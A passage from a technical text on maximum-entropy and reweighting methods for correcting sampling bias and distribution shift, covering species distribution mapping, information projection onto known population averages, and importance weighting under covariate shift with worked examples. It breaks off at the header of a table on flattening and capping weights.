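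Factoring the bias out avoids the noise created by weighting records by 1/s. But its constraints describe πs, so the worst-case guarantee of maximum entropy covers forecasts of where the next record will come from rather than the estimate of π that the analyst wants.

Dudík and colleagues also adapted this procedure for analysts who have only a sample of visited sites. The analyst treats those sites as the whole map, fits the model with q0 as the default, and applies the fitted weights λ to every cell of the real map. Collectors visit sites in proportion to s, so fitting the model to these sites accounts for s without estimating it.

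The visited sites may not cover the full range of a feature. If the highest is at 2,000 metres, for example, an exponential fitted to them could give far too high a value on a 3,000-metre peak. The procedure therefore treats the peak as if it were at 2,000 metres and caps λ·f(x) at its highest value among the visited sites. Dudík and colleagues had no performance guarantee for this version. Phillips and colleagues state that, with many visited sites, it converges to the same answer as factoring out the bias.

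### A four-point example

Factoring the bias out is consistent if π is a Gibbs distribution with default q0. Then π is proportional to q0 exp(λ·f), so πs is proportional to q0·s exp(λ·f) with the same weights, and a fit to enough biased records recovers them. If π is not a Gibbs distribution, the procedure may converge to the wrong member of the family. Dudík and colleagues show this in an example with four points, two features and a uniform default. The table adds the result of making no correction.

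| Features | π | s | πs | Best Gibbs fit to π | Bias factored out | No correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.544 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.256 |
| (1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.136 |
| (1, 1) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.064 |
| D(π‖fit) | | | | 0.193 | 0.262 | 0.485 |

Both features have a mean of 0.5 under π. The uniform distribution already has those means, so it is the best Gibbs fit, and the estimate from debiased averages converges to it.

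In the biased data, the means are 0.2 and 0.32. To factor out the bias, we start from the default q0·s, which here is s. The first feature already has a mean of 0.2 under s, so its weight is zero. The mean of the second feature has to fall from 0.5 to 0.32, which requires a weight of ln(0.32/0.68), or about −0.75. The fit to the biased data is (0.544, 0.256, 0.136, 0.064). Dividing each probability by s gives 1.36, 0.64, 1.36 and 0.64, and normalising gives (0.34, 0.16, 0.34, 0.16).

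The error arises because the two features usually agree under π, and a model with one weight per feature cannot represent that. Collectors mostly visit points where the first feature is 0, and at those points the second is usually 0 too. The fitted model therefore predicts that the second feature is usually 0 everywhere, although it is usually 1 where the first is 1. More records would not fix this, but if the analyst adds the product of the two features as a third feature, π becomes a Gibbs distribution and the procedure recovers it exactly.

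When π is not a Gibbs distribution, factoring the bias out minimises D(πs‖q_λs) rather than D(π‖q_λ). The first divergence is 0.126 for the factored-out answer and 0.193 for the uniform distribution, so the factored-out answer describes the biased data better than the uniform distribution does, but it describes the whole population worse.

Dudík and colleagues prove that this quantity is a Bregman divergence, a measure of how far a convex function F lies above its tangent:

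D_F(u‖v) = F(u) − F(v) − ∇F(v)·(u − v).

Here F(u) = Σ s(x)u(x) ln u(x), and u and v are π and q_λ, each rescaled so that its s-weighted sum is 1. The factor s in F gives errors the most weight in the cells that collectors visit most. That may be acceptable for a map of the area near roads, but it is a drawback for a wilderness survey.

### Which correction works best

Dudík and colleagues first compared the procedures on synthetic data, where they knew the true distributions. They built three target distributions over 10,000 points from ten random features, their squares and their pairwise products. They gave the models only six of the ten features, along with four irrelevant ones and the squares of all ten, so the targets were not quite Gibbs distributions in the features available. The sampling distribution was correlated with the targets. Training sets ranged from 10 to 1,000 records.

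Factoring the bias out always beat making no correction. Debiasing the averages did worse than no correction when there were few records, but it soon did better as records were added, and eventually it overtook factoring the bias out too. This fits the theory, since debiasing makes the averages noisier but has the better limit as the number of records grows. The visited-sites version improved when the number of sites rose from 1,000 to 10,000, but on one of the three targets it did worse than no correction with either number. Dudík and colleagues chose the best margins after seeing how well each setting performed, so these results show how well each method can do when its margins are well chosen.

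They then mapped 226 species in six regions. The training data were museum records and other incidental sightings, and the test data came from planned surveys that recorded both presences and absences. To estimate s, they fitted ordinary maximum entropy to the pooled records of all species in each region. The visited-sites version used the locations of those records directly. The table gives the average AUC, which is the probability that a model ranks a random presence site above a random absence site. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

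| Region | No correction | Averages debiased | Bias factored out | Visited sites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australian Wet Tropics | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Ontario | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| New South Wales | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| New Zealand | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| South America | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Switzerland | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

The visited-sites version performed best, although it had no guarantee. Debiasing the averages performed worst, even with the strongest guarantee of the methods. Half of the species had 57 records or fewer, and debiasing had also performed badly on small samples in the synthetic tests. Dudík and colleagues suspected that the method's confidence intervals were poor. Dudík and Schapire later used knowledge of the selection bias to derive new penalties with stronger guarantees.

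However, all three corrections had a higher, and therefore worse, average log loss than no correction in every region. In Ontario, for example, the visited-sites version scored 13.40 and the uncorrected model 12.89, compared with 14.2 for a uniform map. Dudík and colleagues suggested that this happened because the estimate of s was inaccurate, or because s was zero over large areas.

The choice of test sites probably contributed too. Phillips and colleagues found that the planned surveys mostly covered the same kinds of places as the museum records. Dudík and colleagues had computed the log loss from test presences alone, so a model could score well by predicting where surveyors went. Phillips and colleagues also compared test presences with random sites instead of surveyed absences. This reversed the ranking, with an AUC of 0.82 for the uncorrected models and 0.72 for the corrected ones.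 Surveyed absences are a fairer comparison because they come from the same places as the presences.

### Target-group background

Ecologists rarely have a complete list of visited sites. Phillips and colleagues therefore approximated it with the sites that had records of any species in a target group, a set of species that people record in similar ways, such as all the birds in a region. Any bird record means a birdwatcher visited the site. Maxent, the standard maximum-entropy program for mapping species, represents the available environment with a sample of background sites. Using the target group's sites as the background amounts to the visited-sites version with a uniform q0.

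On the same 226 species, this raised Maxent's average AUC from 0.728 to 0.757. Three other modelling methods improved by similar amounts, and the choice of background mattered about as much as the choice of method. In a preliminary comparison, using the recorded sites directly as background clearly outperformed drawing background sites from a fitted model of survey effort.

The largest improvement was for the golden-crowned kinglet, a bird that lives across most of Ontario. The uncorrected map looked like a map of survey effort, concentrated in the south, and its AUC was 0.34, worse than guessing. With target-group background, the AUC rose to 0.84. The new map mainly excluded the southern tip of the province, where the forest is mostly deciduous. It also predicted the kinglet strongly in the far northeast, where there is little evidence that the bird breeds.

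Phillips and colleagues considered whether the method works only because it concentrates training on the kinds of sites that the test surveys visited. Across the ten target groups, Maxent's improvement had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the bias in the training data and 0.81 with the similarity between training and test sites. They concluded that correcting the training bias was enough to explain Maxent's improvement. But with only ten groups, the difference between 0.87 and 0.81 is weak evidence, and for the other three methods, improvement correlated more strongly with the similarity between training and test sites.

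Arens, van Tiel and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested the idea on 5,771 plant species worldwide. They trained a neural network on public plant records and evaluated it on vegetation plots with complete species lists. Switching from random to target-group background raised the average AUC from 0.801 to 0.855, while the average AUC differed by at most 0.005 between the network architectures they tried. Their network is not a maximum-entropy model, so this result supports using target-group background more than it supports the q0·s rule.

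*Applying the maximum entropy principle to neural networks enhances multi-species distribution models* (2024) uses target-group background in a neural version of Maxent. The target group is all the species being modeled. According to the paper, the correction should work when people report those species together with the species of interest, as in a recording scheme for a whole biological group.

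That condition can fail if different people record different species. *Ghost in the Prairie*, a study of the swift fox, drew its 10,000 background sites from sightings of vertebrates and their close relatives by observers who had reported at least one swift fox. The background sites and the fox sightings therefore come from the same observers, but some observers may have chosen places because foxes live there, in which case s depends on π.

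### When survey effort and habitat look alike

Records from one species are not enough to separate survey effort from habitat. For any positive function g, multiplying π by g and dividing s by g leaves πs unchanged. In the four-point example, someone who ignored the bias and someone who knew s would both fit (0.544, 0.256, 0.136, 0.064) to the biased data. The first person's map would put 80% of the species at points where the first feature is 0, while the second's would put the correct share, 50%, there. Both assumptions about s fit the records equally well, so any evidence for one over the other has to come from outside the records.

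Target-group records do not isolate s either, because they are distributed in proportion to s multiplied by the group's abundance. Suppose collectors visit valleys and uplands equally, but birds as a whole are twice as dense in the valleys. After the correction, a bird species that is equally common in both would appear half as common in the valleys as in the uplands. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that when a group lives in only part of a region, it can look as if collectors sampled the region unevenly.

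Estimating s from the records of the species itself is riskier still. *Climatic Niche Contraction and Refugial Persistence of an Invasive Tephritid Pest* maps a fruit fly in the Arabian Peninsula and estimates survey effort from a smoothed density of its records. The paper acknowledges that this density may partly reflect farmland, since most records come from areas that grow a lot of fruit. The fly may really be more common there, so the correction could remove part of its habitat from the map. In the extreme case, an estimate of s that matched the records exactly would already satisfy every constraint when used as the default, so all the weights would be zero and the map would be uniform whatever the records contained.

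A correct s is not always enough, because the probability of a visit may depend on whether the species is present, even among sites with the same features. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a pioneer plant that grows on disturbed ground near roads and towns, where collectors also go. If the features describe only the climate, the correction attributes some of the plant's real abundance near roads to survey effort. Adding a measure of disturbance to the features would address this.

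Wightman, Eckert and colleagues (2025), in *Where Climate Change and Sampling Bias Collide*, tested bias corrections on about 700 land vertebrate species in Canada. On held-out records with the same bias as the training data, target-group background scored 0.81 lower than no correction on a standardised scale. On species checklists from national parks, it scored 0.44 higher than no correction, and its maps agreed better with published range maps. Ordinary cross-validation would therefore have led an analyst to reject a correction that improved the maps.

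They also tried adding the local density of records as a feature, then setting it to the same value everywhere when drawing the map. This is closely related to the q0·s rule, which is equivalent to adding ln s as a feature with its weight fixed at 1. Here the model instead estimates how strongly survey effort affects the records. This correction scored highest on both the checklists and the range maps.

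The corrected maps still disagreed widely. The average number of species per cell was about 18 without a correction, 46 with target-group background and 127 with record density as a feature. The last method predicted nearly as many species in the north as in the south, which Wightman and colleagues consider unrealistic. Forecasts also differed. Under severe warming, the uncorrected models predicted that the average species' range in Canada would grow 3.5-fold by 2080, compared with 1.9-fold for target-group background and 1.5-fold for record density.

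Much of the disagreement was in the north, where there are few records. The sampled sites covered only 18% of the range of temperature and precipitation in Canada, and 62% in the United States. All three procedures of Dudík and colleagues assume that collectors have some chance of visiting every cell. Where s is zero, πs is zero whatever π is, so the map there depends on the default and on extrapolation from the visited cells.

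## Using known facts about the test population

An analyst may have no test data but know a few averages for the test population, such as the share of women from a census. The training distribution p_tr is then the natural default, because it is the best available description of everything these averages leave open. The analyst models the test distribution as the distribution closest to p_tr in relative entropy among those that match these averages. Information theorists call it the I-projection of p_tr. The rule of choosing this distribution is called the principle of minimum discriminating information and goes back to Kullback's work in the 1950s. Sutter, Krause and Kuhn (2021) built a learning method on this principle in *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information*.

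### The tilt

Let ψ(x,y) be the features whose test averages the analyst knows, and let a be those averages. This is the original maximum-entropy problem with q0 = p_tr, so the solution is a Gibbs distribution:

p_λ(x,y) = p_tr(x,y) exp(λ·ψ(x,y)) / Z_λ.

An identity from *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) shows how much the projection can gain over the training distribution. Take any distribution q that satisfies the facts. Since ln(p_λ/p_tr) = λ·ψ − ln Z_λ,

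D(q‖p_tr) = D(q‖p_λ) + λ·a − ln Z_λ.

The last two terms are the same for every such q, and setting q = p_λ shows that they add up to D(p_λ‖p_tr). Hence

D(q‖p_tr) = D(q‖p_λ) + D(p_λ‖p_tr).

If the facts are true, p_te satisfies them, so the projection p_λ is closer to p_te than the training distribution p_tr is, by exactly D(p_λ‖p_tr).

The factor exp(λ·ψ)/Z_λ weights the training examples. If ψ depends only on x, every label at a given x gets the same weight, so p(y|x) stays the same as in training and the result is covariate shift. If ψ depends only on y, every input with a given label gets the same weight, so p(x|y) stays the same and the result is label shift.

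Suppose the training data are 80% men and 20% women, with disease rates of 30% and 10%, and a census shows that the test population is half women. The weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for men and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for women. The estimated disease rate falls from 26% to 20%. The relative entropy of the reweighted distribution from the training distribution is 0.5 ln 0.625 + 0.5 ln 2.5, or about 0.22 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The table compares this fact with others the analyst might have.

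| Known facts | Share of women | Rate in men | Rate in women | Overall rate | Relative entropy from training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20% | 30% | 10% | 26% | 0 |
| Half are women | 50% | 30% | 10% | 20% | 0.223 |
| 20% have the disease | 21% | 23% | 7% | 20% | 0.010 |
| Half are women and 26% have the disease | 50% | 38% | 14% | 26% | 0.234 |

The last row is a factorizable joint shift. A feature can also combine x and y in ways that do not factor. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (2026) fits a tilt that depends on both x and y, using unlabelled test inputs. It averages the tilt over the training p(y|x) to get a weight for each input, then chooses the tilt that makes the weighted training inputs resemble the test inputs.

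A known range works like a margin. If between 45% and 55% of the population are women, the projection has 45% women, and the estimated disease rate is 21%. *The Information Projection in Moment Inequality Models* (2021) proves that the projection exists and is unique even with infinitely many such inequalities, under a mild condition on the tails. By a 1975 theorem of Csiszár's, which *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (2022) restates, the identity above becomes an inequality, and the projection is still at least D(p_λ‖p_tr) closer to the truth. But the nearest edge of the range can be an optimistic choice. In one of Sutter and colleagues' examples, a manufacturer expects a recession to cut demand by at least some percentage, and under the projection demand falls by exactly that percentage.

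### A true fact can make predictions worse

The guarantee covers the joint distribution of x and y, but a classifier needs only p(y|x). Suppose the second row of the table is the true test distribution, but the analyst knows only that 20% of the population has the disease. The projection is then the third row, which is 0.01 nats closer to the test distribution than the training distribution is. But the training data had the right disease rate for each sex, and the projection changes these rates from 30% and 10% to 23% and 7%. This makes the log loss for predicting disease from sex about 0.008 higher than with no correction.

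The statistic an agency happens to publish determines which kind of shift the model assumes. An analyst who expects covariate shift should be wary of using a label average alone.

Facts about x alone leave p(y|x) unchanged, but they may describe the new inputs badly. Sheng, Sun and Huang (2026), in *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift*, study this problem when estimating an average outcome. They weight each training row in proportion to exp(λ·ψ(x)), a method Hainmueller introduced in 2012 as entropy balancing. Under covariate shift, the weighted average converges to the correct value if either the logarithm of the density ratio or the expected outcome given x is linear in ψ. In the first case, the projection is the true test distribution. In the second, the average outcome depends only on the averages of ψ, which the weights match, so other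 errors in the input distribution don't affect the result.

Their simulations show what happens when both conditions fail. The analyst knew the averages of three inputs and of the square of one, but the shift and the outcome also depended on the product of two inputs. With 1,000 people in each population, balancing reduced the bias from −0.344 to −0.113, hardly better than the −0.115 that remained after balancing with 500 in each. Doubling the data narrowed the 95% confidence intervals around the wrong value, and the share that contained the true average fell from 81% to 66%.

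The same paper uses American cancer registry data to estimate deaths among 1,395 low-income breast cancer patients from the records of 3,140 high-income patients. The known facts were the mean and variance of tumour size and the shares of patients by age group, stage and three receptor types. Balancing brought the estimated death rates closer to the actual ones but left a gap. Sheng and colleagues then let the density ratio depend on the product of tumour size and age, and dropped two receptor types from it so that the known averages could still determine the weights. The new estimates were close to the actual rates, but the high-income patients were diagnosed in 2010 and the low-income patients in 2015, so some of the original gap may reflect a change in p(y|x), which no correction to the inputs would address.

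### The conditional limit theorem

Many distributions fit the facts, so choosing the one closest to the training distribution needs some justification. Sutter and colleagues rely on the conditional limit theorem. If N examples are drawn independently from p_tr and their average of ψ happens to satisfy the facts, then the distribution of any single example, conditional on this, approaches the I-projection as N grows.

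In *Maximum Entropy and Conditional Probability*, Van Campenhout and Cover (1981) prove a version for a sample average that equals a given value. If that value is the true mean, learning the sample average hardly changes the distribution of a single example. If it is some other value, we can tilt the distribution so that its mean is that value. Tilting multiplies the probability of every sample with the required average by the same factor, so it does not change the probabilities given that average, and the first case applies to the tilted distribution.

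The result is exact in the example with men and women. If 500 of 1,000 people drawn from the training distribution happen to be women, a person chosen at random from the 1,000 is a woman with probability 1/2, and the disease rates are still 30% for men and 10% for women.

However, the probability of drawing 500 women is below 10⁻⁹⁸, so chance is not a plausible explanation for a population that is half women. Whatever caused the difference may have changed other things too. For instance, a population with more women may also be older, because women live longer. The theorem describes a test population that differs from the training population by chance, which is a reasonable starting point if the analyst knows nothing about the cause.

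Sutter and colleagues also prove that any test distribution is an I-projection of the training distribution, provided that everything possible at test is also possible in training. If ψ is ln(p_te/p_tr) and its required average is D(p_te‖p_tr), then setting λ = 1 multiplies p_tr by p_te/p_tr, which gives p_te. The form is therefore flexible enough for any such shift. But the analyst must already know the density ratio to write down this feature, so the result gives no reason to think that the averages in a census are enough.

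### Allowing for a small sample

The analyst has only a sample from p_tr, so the projection contains sampling error. Sutter and colleagues first project the sample onto the known facts by weighting its rows. For each candidate model, they then find the highest expected loss under any distribution Q that satisfies the facts and lies within a radius r of the projected sample, meaning that D(projected sample‖Q) ≤ r. They choose the model with the lowest worst-case loss. Because Q is the second argument of the relative entropy, it can put probability on outcomes that never occur in the sample, up to a total of 1 − e^(−r).

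They state that the chosen model's true expected loss under the projection of p_tr exceeds the computed worst case with probability at most e^(−rN+o(N)), where o(N) is a term that grows more slowly than N. If there are only K possible outcomes, they replace this term with a factor of (N+1)^K, which gives a bound for every N. They also show that no other continuous rule based on the projected sample has both the same guarantee and a lower computed value in the limit.

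An example shows the size of the allowance. If having the disease counts as the loss and 1,000 training rows match the training distribution exactly, the projected rate is 20%. A radius of 0.003 makes e^(−rN) equal to 5%, and the highest disease rate within that radius is about 23%. Because there are four possible outcomes, the version that holds for every N needs a radius of 0.031, which raises the computed rate to about 31%.

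But the exponent in these bounds is too favourable. The proof relies on the claim that projecting two distributions never increases the relative entropy between them, but in the example it can. Suppose the sample matches the training distribution except that 5% of the women in it have the disease instead of 10%. Women are a fifth of the sample, so its relative entropy from the training distribution is 0.2 × 0.0167, or 0.0033. After projection, women are half of both distributions, and the relative entropy rises to 0.5 × 0.0167, or 0.0084. Errors among the women are therefore more likely than the bound allows. For a loss that only women can incur, the probability of exceeding the computed value shrinks roughly like e^(−0.4rN), not e^(−rN). The gap between the exponents grows as the heavily weighted group gets rarer in training.

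Even with a corrected exponent, the bound would apply to the projection of p_tr, which equals the real test distribution only if the known facts capture the whole shift. Suppose the women in the training data were unusually young and the disease rate among women in the test population is 30%. The overall test rate is then 30%, but the projection still gives 20%. With more training data, the analyst can use a smaller radius for the same confidence, and the computed value approaches 20%. The real test distribution is 0.058 from the projection, so a radius of 0.003 is far too small to include it.

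A larger radius could cover incomplete facts as well as sampling error, but how large it should be cannot be determined from the training data. Sutter and colleagues note that analysts usually choose r by cross-validation, which, without a correction, measures the loss under p_tr. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) describes the wider choice between planning for a typical test distribution and the hardest one that the facts allow. The hardest one is often too extreme to be useful. For example, if we know only that half the population are women, the disease rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

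### How the methods performed

Sutter and colleagues first tested their method on simulated data with five inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1 in training. At test, each input's average rose from 0.5 to 0.533. Over 1,000 runs, the method had a lower and less variable test loss than ordinary training. Its average loss was similar to that of weighting by the true density ratio, but less variable. However, the method also used the average label, which density-ratio weighting did not. The inputs determined the label exactly in this simulation, so p(y|x) could not change and using the average label could not cause the kind of error seen in the disease example.

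In a more realistic test, the 20 training patients came from the oldest 20% of the men in a heart disease data set of 303 people. The known facts were the averages of five inputs and the label over all 303, each to within 0.001. For some values of r, the method misclassified about as few patients as logistic regression trained on the full data set.

That is a striking result for 20 patients, but it requires more than the population's demographics. The method also uses the label average, which reveals how common heart disease is, and an analyst would need test labels to find out which values of r work well. The design also fits the method's assumptions poorly, because no weighting of 20 men can match a population that includes women, and no weighting of patients over 60 can produce an average age below 60. If a fact lies outside the range of the training rows, the projection of the sample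 does not exist. If the analyst omits the fact, the predictions rely on the assumption that the disease follows the same pattern in the missing groups.

The other application is off-policy evaluation, which uses records of decisions made under an old rule to estimate how much a new rule would cost. In the example, a shop decides how much stock to order, with five possible stock levels and four order sizes. The analyst doesn't know the costs, but knows both ordering rules and how stock levels change. That is enough to calculate how often each rule leads to each of the 20 combinations of stock and order, so the density ratio is known exactly. The projection of p_tr is then the real test distribution, so incomplete facts are no longer a concern.

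The method weights the sample by the density ratios raised to a power λ. It chooses λ to match the known average, and λ approaches 1 as the sample grows. Over 1,000 runs with randomly chosen rules, the method was more accurate and less variable at small r than weighting by the ratios themselves, whether or not those weights were capped at 4. However, a small radius gives little protection. With 20 possible outcomes and 1,000 records, the radius must be about 0.14 for the stated finite-sample bound to reach 95% confidence, even before any correction to the bound's exponent.

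In *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift*, Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026) ran a larger test on real data. They predicted blood lead levels in an American health survey, training on 1,000 people surveyed at least ten years before or after the test population. The known facts were each racial group's size, average inputs and average lead level in the test population, so both p(x) and p(y|x) could change. Averaged over 15 pairs of years, projection reduced the mean squared error from 0.107 to 0.087 when the facts came from 800 people, and to 0.095 when they came from only 10.

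Their own method did better, with errors of 0.074 and 0.085. It fits a model to the training data, uses the facts to estimate how the model should change, and makes only a fraction of that change:

γ = (1/n_tr + δ²) / (1/n_tr + δ² + 1/n_te).

Here n_tr is the number of training rows, n_te is the number of people the facts are based on, and δ² measures how far the difference between the two sets of averages exceeds what sampling error would explain. The change is therefore smaller when the facts are noisy and larger when there is strong evidence of a shift.

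Caution about noisy facts does not explain the whole advantage. With facts from 800 people, making the full change also gave an error of 0.074. Zhang and Rothenhäusler prove that the full change and projection agree in large samples if the shift consists of many small random changes to the distribution. The difference in the lead data may arise because there are up to 18 facts for each racial group, and matching so many averages with 1,000 rows can require very uneven weights. For some pairs of years, projection gave a higher error than making no adjustment.

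## Reweighting training examples under covariate shift

A few known averages describe the test inputs only roughly. An analyst with a sample of unlabelled test inputs can instead estimate the whole density ratio, w(x) = p_te(x)/p_tr(x). Importance weighting then multiplies each training example's loss by w(x).

### From training loss to test loss

Because covariate shift leaves p(y|x) unchanged, any fixed model with loss ℓ(x,y) satisfies

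Σ p_te(x) p(y|x) ℓ(x,y) = Σ p_tr(x) p(y|x) w(x) ℓ(x,y).

The left side is the expected test loss. The right side is the expected value of the weighted training loss, so the average of w(x_i)ℓ(x_i,y_i) over the training examples is an unbiased estimate of the test loss. *Discriminative Learning Under Covariate Shift* (Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) states the condition that every input that can occur at test can also occur in training. If 10% of the test inputs can never occur in training, the weighted loss leaves them out, and the weights average 0.9 instead of 1. The estimate is also unbiased only for a model fixed in advance. If the analyst picks a model because its weighted loss is low, its test loss will usually be higher than that weighted loss, just as in ordinary training.

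For a maximum-entropy classifier, the weights enter both the objective and the constraints:

minimise Σ_i w_i D(p(·|x_i)‖q0(·|x_i)) subject to Σ_i w_i Σ_y p(y|x_i) f_j(x_i,y) = Σ_i w_i f_j(x_i,y_i) for every feature j.

The measured averages are now estimates of test averages. When we set the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero, w_i multiplies every term that involves x_i and cancels, so the solution is still a Gibbs distribution. The weights change only λ, which now minimises the weighted log loss. The worst-case guarantee changes too, because the training inputs now appear in their test proportions. (The robust classifiers in the next section include this problem as a special case.)

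In the plant survey, valleys supply 80% of the training sites but make up 20% of the region. If the plant grows at 50% of valley sites and 10% of upland sites, a model with only an intercept predicts 42% everywhere when trained without weights. With weights of 0.25 for valley sites and 4 for upland sites, it predicts 18%, the correct share for the region. If the model also has a feature for terrain, it predicts 50% for valleys and 10% for uplands with or without the weights.

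### Estimating the density ratio

Estimating p_te(x) and p_tr(x) separately and dividing is straightforward but error-prone, because density estimation is hard when x has many dimensions and small errors in the denominator become large errors in the ratio. Three other methods avoid density estimation.

Bickel and colleagues train a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. The steps are:

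1. Pool the n_tr training inputs with the n_te test inputs and label each by its origin, ignoring the original labels y.
2. Fit a probabilistic classifier, such as logistic regression, that estimates the probability c(x) that an input came from the training set.
3. Give each training example the weight (n_tr/n_te)(1/c(x) − 1).
4. Fit the model for y with these weights.

Step 3 applies Bayes' rule. In the plant survey, 800 of 1,000 training sites would be in the valleys, compared with 200 of 1,000 random sites from the region, so c is 0.8 in the valleys and the weight is 1/0.8 − 1 = 0.25. In the uplands, c is 0.2 and the weight is 4. Where c is small, a small error in c changes the weight a lot. With equal sample sizes, c = 0.02 gives a weight of 49 and c = 0.01 gives 99, so an error of one percentage point roughly doubles the weight.

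Direct Kullback–Leibler fitting, from Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, models the ratio as ŵ(x) = Σ_l α_l φ_l(x), with non-negative coefficients α_l. The functions φ_l are usually Gaussian bumps centred on test inputs, where the ratio tends to be large. The method minimises the relative entropy D(p_te‖ŵ·p_tr). Only one part of this depends on ŵ, so the problem becomes

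maximise the average of ln ŵ(x) over the test inputs, subject to an average of ŵ(x) over the training inputs equal to 1.

This problem is convex. If we replace the sum of bumps with exp(λ·ψ(x))/Z, the objective becomes λ times the test average of ψ, minus ln Z. This is the dual of the projection onto known facts, so it gives the same weights as that projection when the averages come from the test inputs instead of a census.

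The analyst chooses the width of the bumps without using labels, by holding back some test inputs and picking the width that gives the highest average ln ŵ on them. Sugiyama and colleagues prove that the error shrinks at a rate of 1/√n for a fixed set of functions, and slightly more slowly for bumps centred on the data, if the true ratio stays between two positive constants.

Kernel mean matching skips the function and finds a weight for each training example. Huang, Smola and colleagues (2006), in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, proposed it. A kernel measures the similarity of two inputs and implicitly defines a long, possibly infinite, list of features Φ(x). The method chooses weights α_i to minimise

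‖(1/n_tr) Σ_i α_i Φ(x_i) − (1/n_te) Σ_j Φ(x_j)‖²,

where i runs over training inputs and j over test inputs. Each weight must lie between 0 and a cap B, and their average must be close to 1. These are moment constraints again, with a penalty for mismatch in place of exact matching. With a universal kernel, equal feature averages mean equal distributions. With only a few features, many sets of weights match equally well, and the method lacks the entropy criterion that would choose the most even one.

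Yu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Analysis of Kernel Mean Matching Under Covariate Shift*, prove error bounds that depend on how smoothly the outcome varies with x and on the richness of the kernel. Kernel mean matching gives weights only at the training inputs, so analysts cannot score it on held-out test inputs, as they can with direct fitting. A later variant weights the test examples too.

All three methods estimate the ratio before the analyst fits the model for y, and Bickel and colleagues point out that this order generally misses the joint optimum. They fit both models together instead. Zhang, Yamane and colleagues (2020), in *A One-step Approach to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, also combine the steps. For a loss that never exceeds b, they prove that half the squared test loss is at most

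(expected training loss with weights g)² + b² × (mean squared difference between g and the density ratio),

and they minimise this bound over the model and g together. The best g for a given model lies below the density ratio by an amount proportional to the loss, so the method trusts the hardest examples less than full weighting would.

### What uneven weights cost

Suppose that 1,000 training examples include ten with a weight of 50, and the other 990 have weights of about 0.505. The weights average 1, as they should, but ten examples carry half the total. The effective sample size is

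(Σw)²/Σw² = 1,000²/(10 × 50² + 990 × 0.505²) ≈ 40.

A weighted average from these data is therefore about as precise as an average of 40 equally weighted examples, so the margins on the moment constraints should be about five times as wide as they would be with 1,000 equally weighted examples.

In large samples, the effective sample size is roughly the number of examples divided by the expected squared weight, E[w²]. E[w²] can grow quickly with the number of inputs. If a single input has a standard normal distribution in training and its mean shifts by δ at test, then E[w²] = exp(δ²). For independent inputs, these factors multiply. Twenty inputs that each shift by half a standard deviation give E[w²] = exp(5), or about 148, so 1,000 examples have an effective sample size of about seven.

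The effective sample size can also be high when the sample misses much of the test population. Suppose one kind of input makes up 0.1% of the training population and half of the test population. A sample of 1,000 training examples has a 37% chance of containing no inputs of this kind. All the observed weights are then equal, so the effective sample size is 1,000, even though the sample has no examples from half the test population. An average weight of about 0.5 would reveal the problem, unless the analyst has already rescaled the weights to average 1.

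### Bounds with known weights

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, ask how far the weighted training loss can fall below the true test loss. They assume that the analyst knows the density ratio exactly and that the loss lies between 0 and 1. Classification error meets the second assumption, but log loss does not because it has no upper limit.

If no weight exceeds M, then for one fixed model and m training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

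test loss ≤ weighted training loss + 2M ln(1/δ)/(3m) + √(2E[w²] ln(1/δ)/m).

For a finite set of candidate models, the bound adds the logarithm of the number of models to ln(1/δ). In the example with ten heavy weights, M is 50 and E[w²] is about 25. At 95% confidence, the two extra terms total 0.49, compared with 0.08 if all weights were 1. A simpler bound that uses only M would allow an error of about 2, which is useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1.

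Often no such M exists. Shalizi (2012), in *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"*, gives the example of two normal distributions with equal variances and means only 0.05 apart. They are almost identical, yet their density ratio is unbounded. The huge weights occur only at inputs that are very unlikely under both distributions, and E[w²] is 1.0025.

Cortes and colleagues therefore prove a second bound that requires only a finite E[w²], positive weights and a set of models with finite pseudo-dimension p, a measure of how flexible the set is. It holds for all the models at once:

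test loss ≤ weighted training loss + 2^(5/4) √E[w²] ((p ln(2me/p) + ln(4/δ))/m)^(3/8).

The exponent 3/8 is slightly worse than the usual 1/2, so ignoring the logarithm, halving the extra term takes about 6.3 times as much data instead of four times.

For normal distributions, E[w²] is finite only if the training standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the test standard deviation. Cortes and colleagues tried ratios of 0.75 and 0.3 between the two in a two-dimensional simulation with mixtures of normals. Importance weighting learned quickly at 0.75, but at 0.3 the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 training examples.

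They also prove a lower bound. When the weights are bounded but uneven enough, and the candidates include a model that is always wrong, the weighted loss of some model differs from its test loss by at least √((E[w²] − 1)/(4m)) with a small but fixed probability. The result comes from the always-wrong model, whose weighted loss equals the average weight and so varies from sample to sample. Dividing by the sum of the weights would remove that error but introduce a slight bias.

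### Flattening and capping

Analysts can accept some bias in exchange for more even weights. Flattening raises each weight to a power γ between 0 and 1, so γ = 0 gives ordinary training and γ = 1 gives full weighting. Relative weighting replaces the density ratio with

p_te(x)/(a·p_te(x) + (1 − a)·p_tr(x)),

which never exceeds 1/a. Capping cuts every weight above a chosen limit down to that limit. The table applies each remedy to the earlier example, in which the ten heavy examples stand for half of the test population.

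| Weights | Share of total weight on the ten examples | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- |
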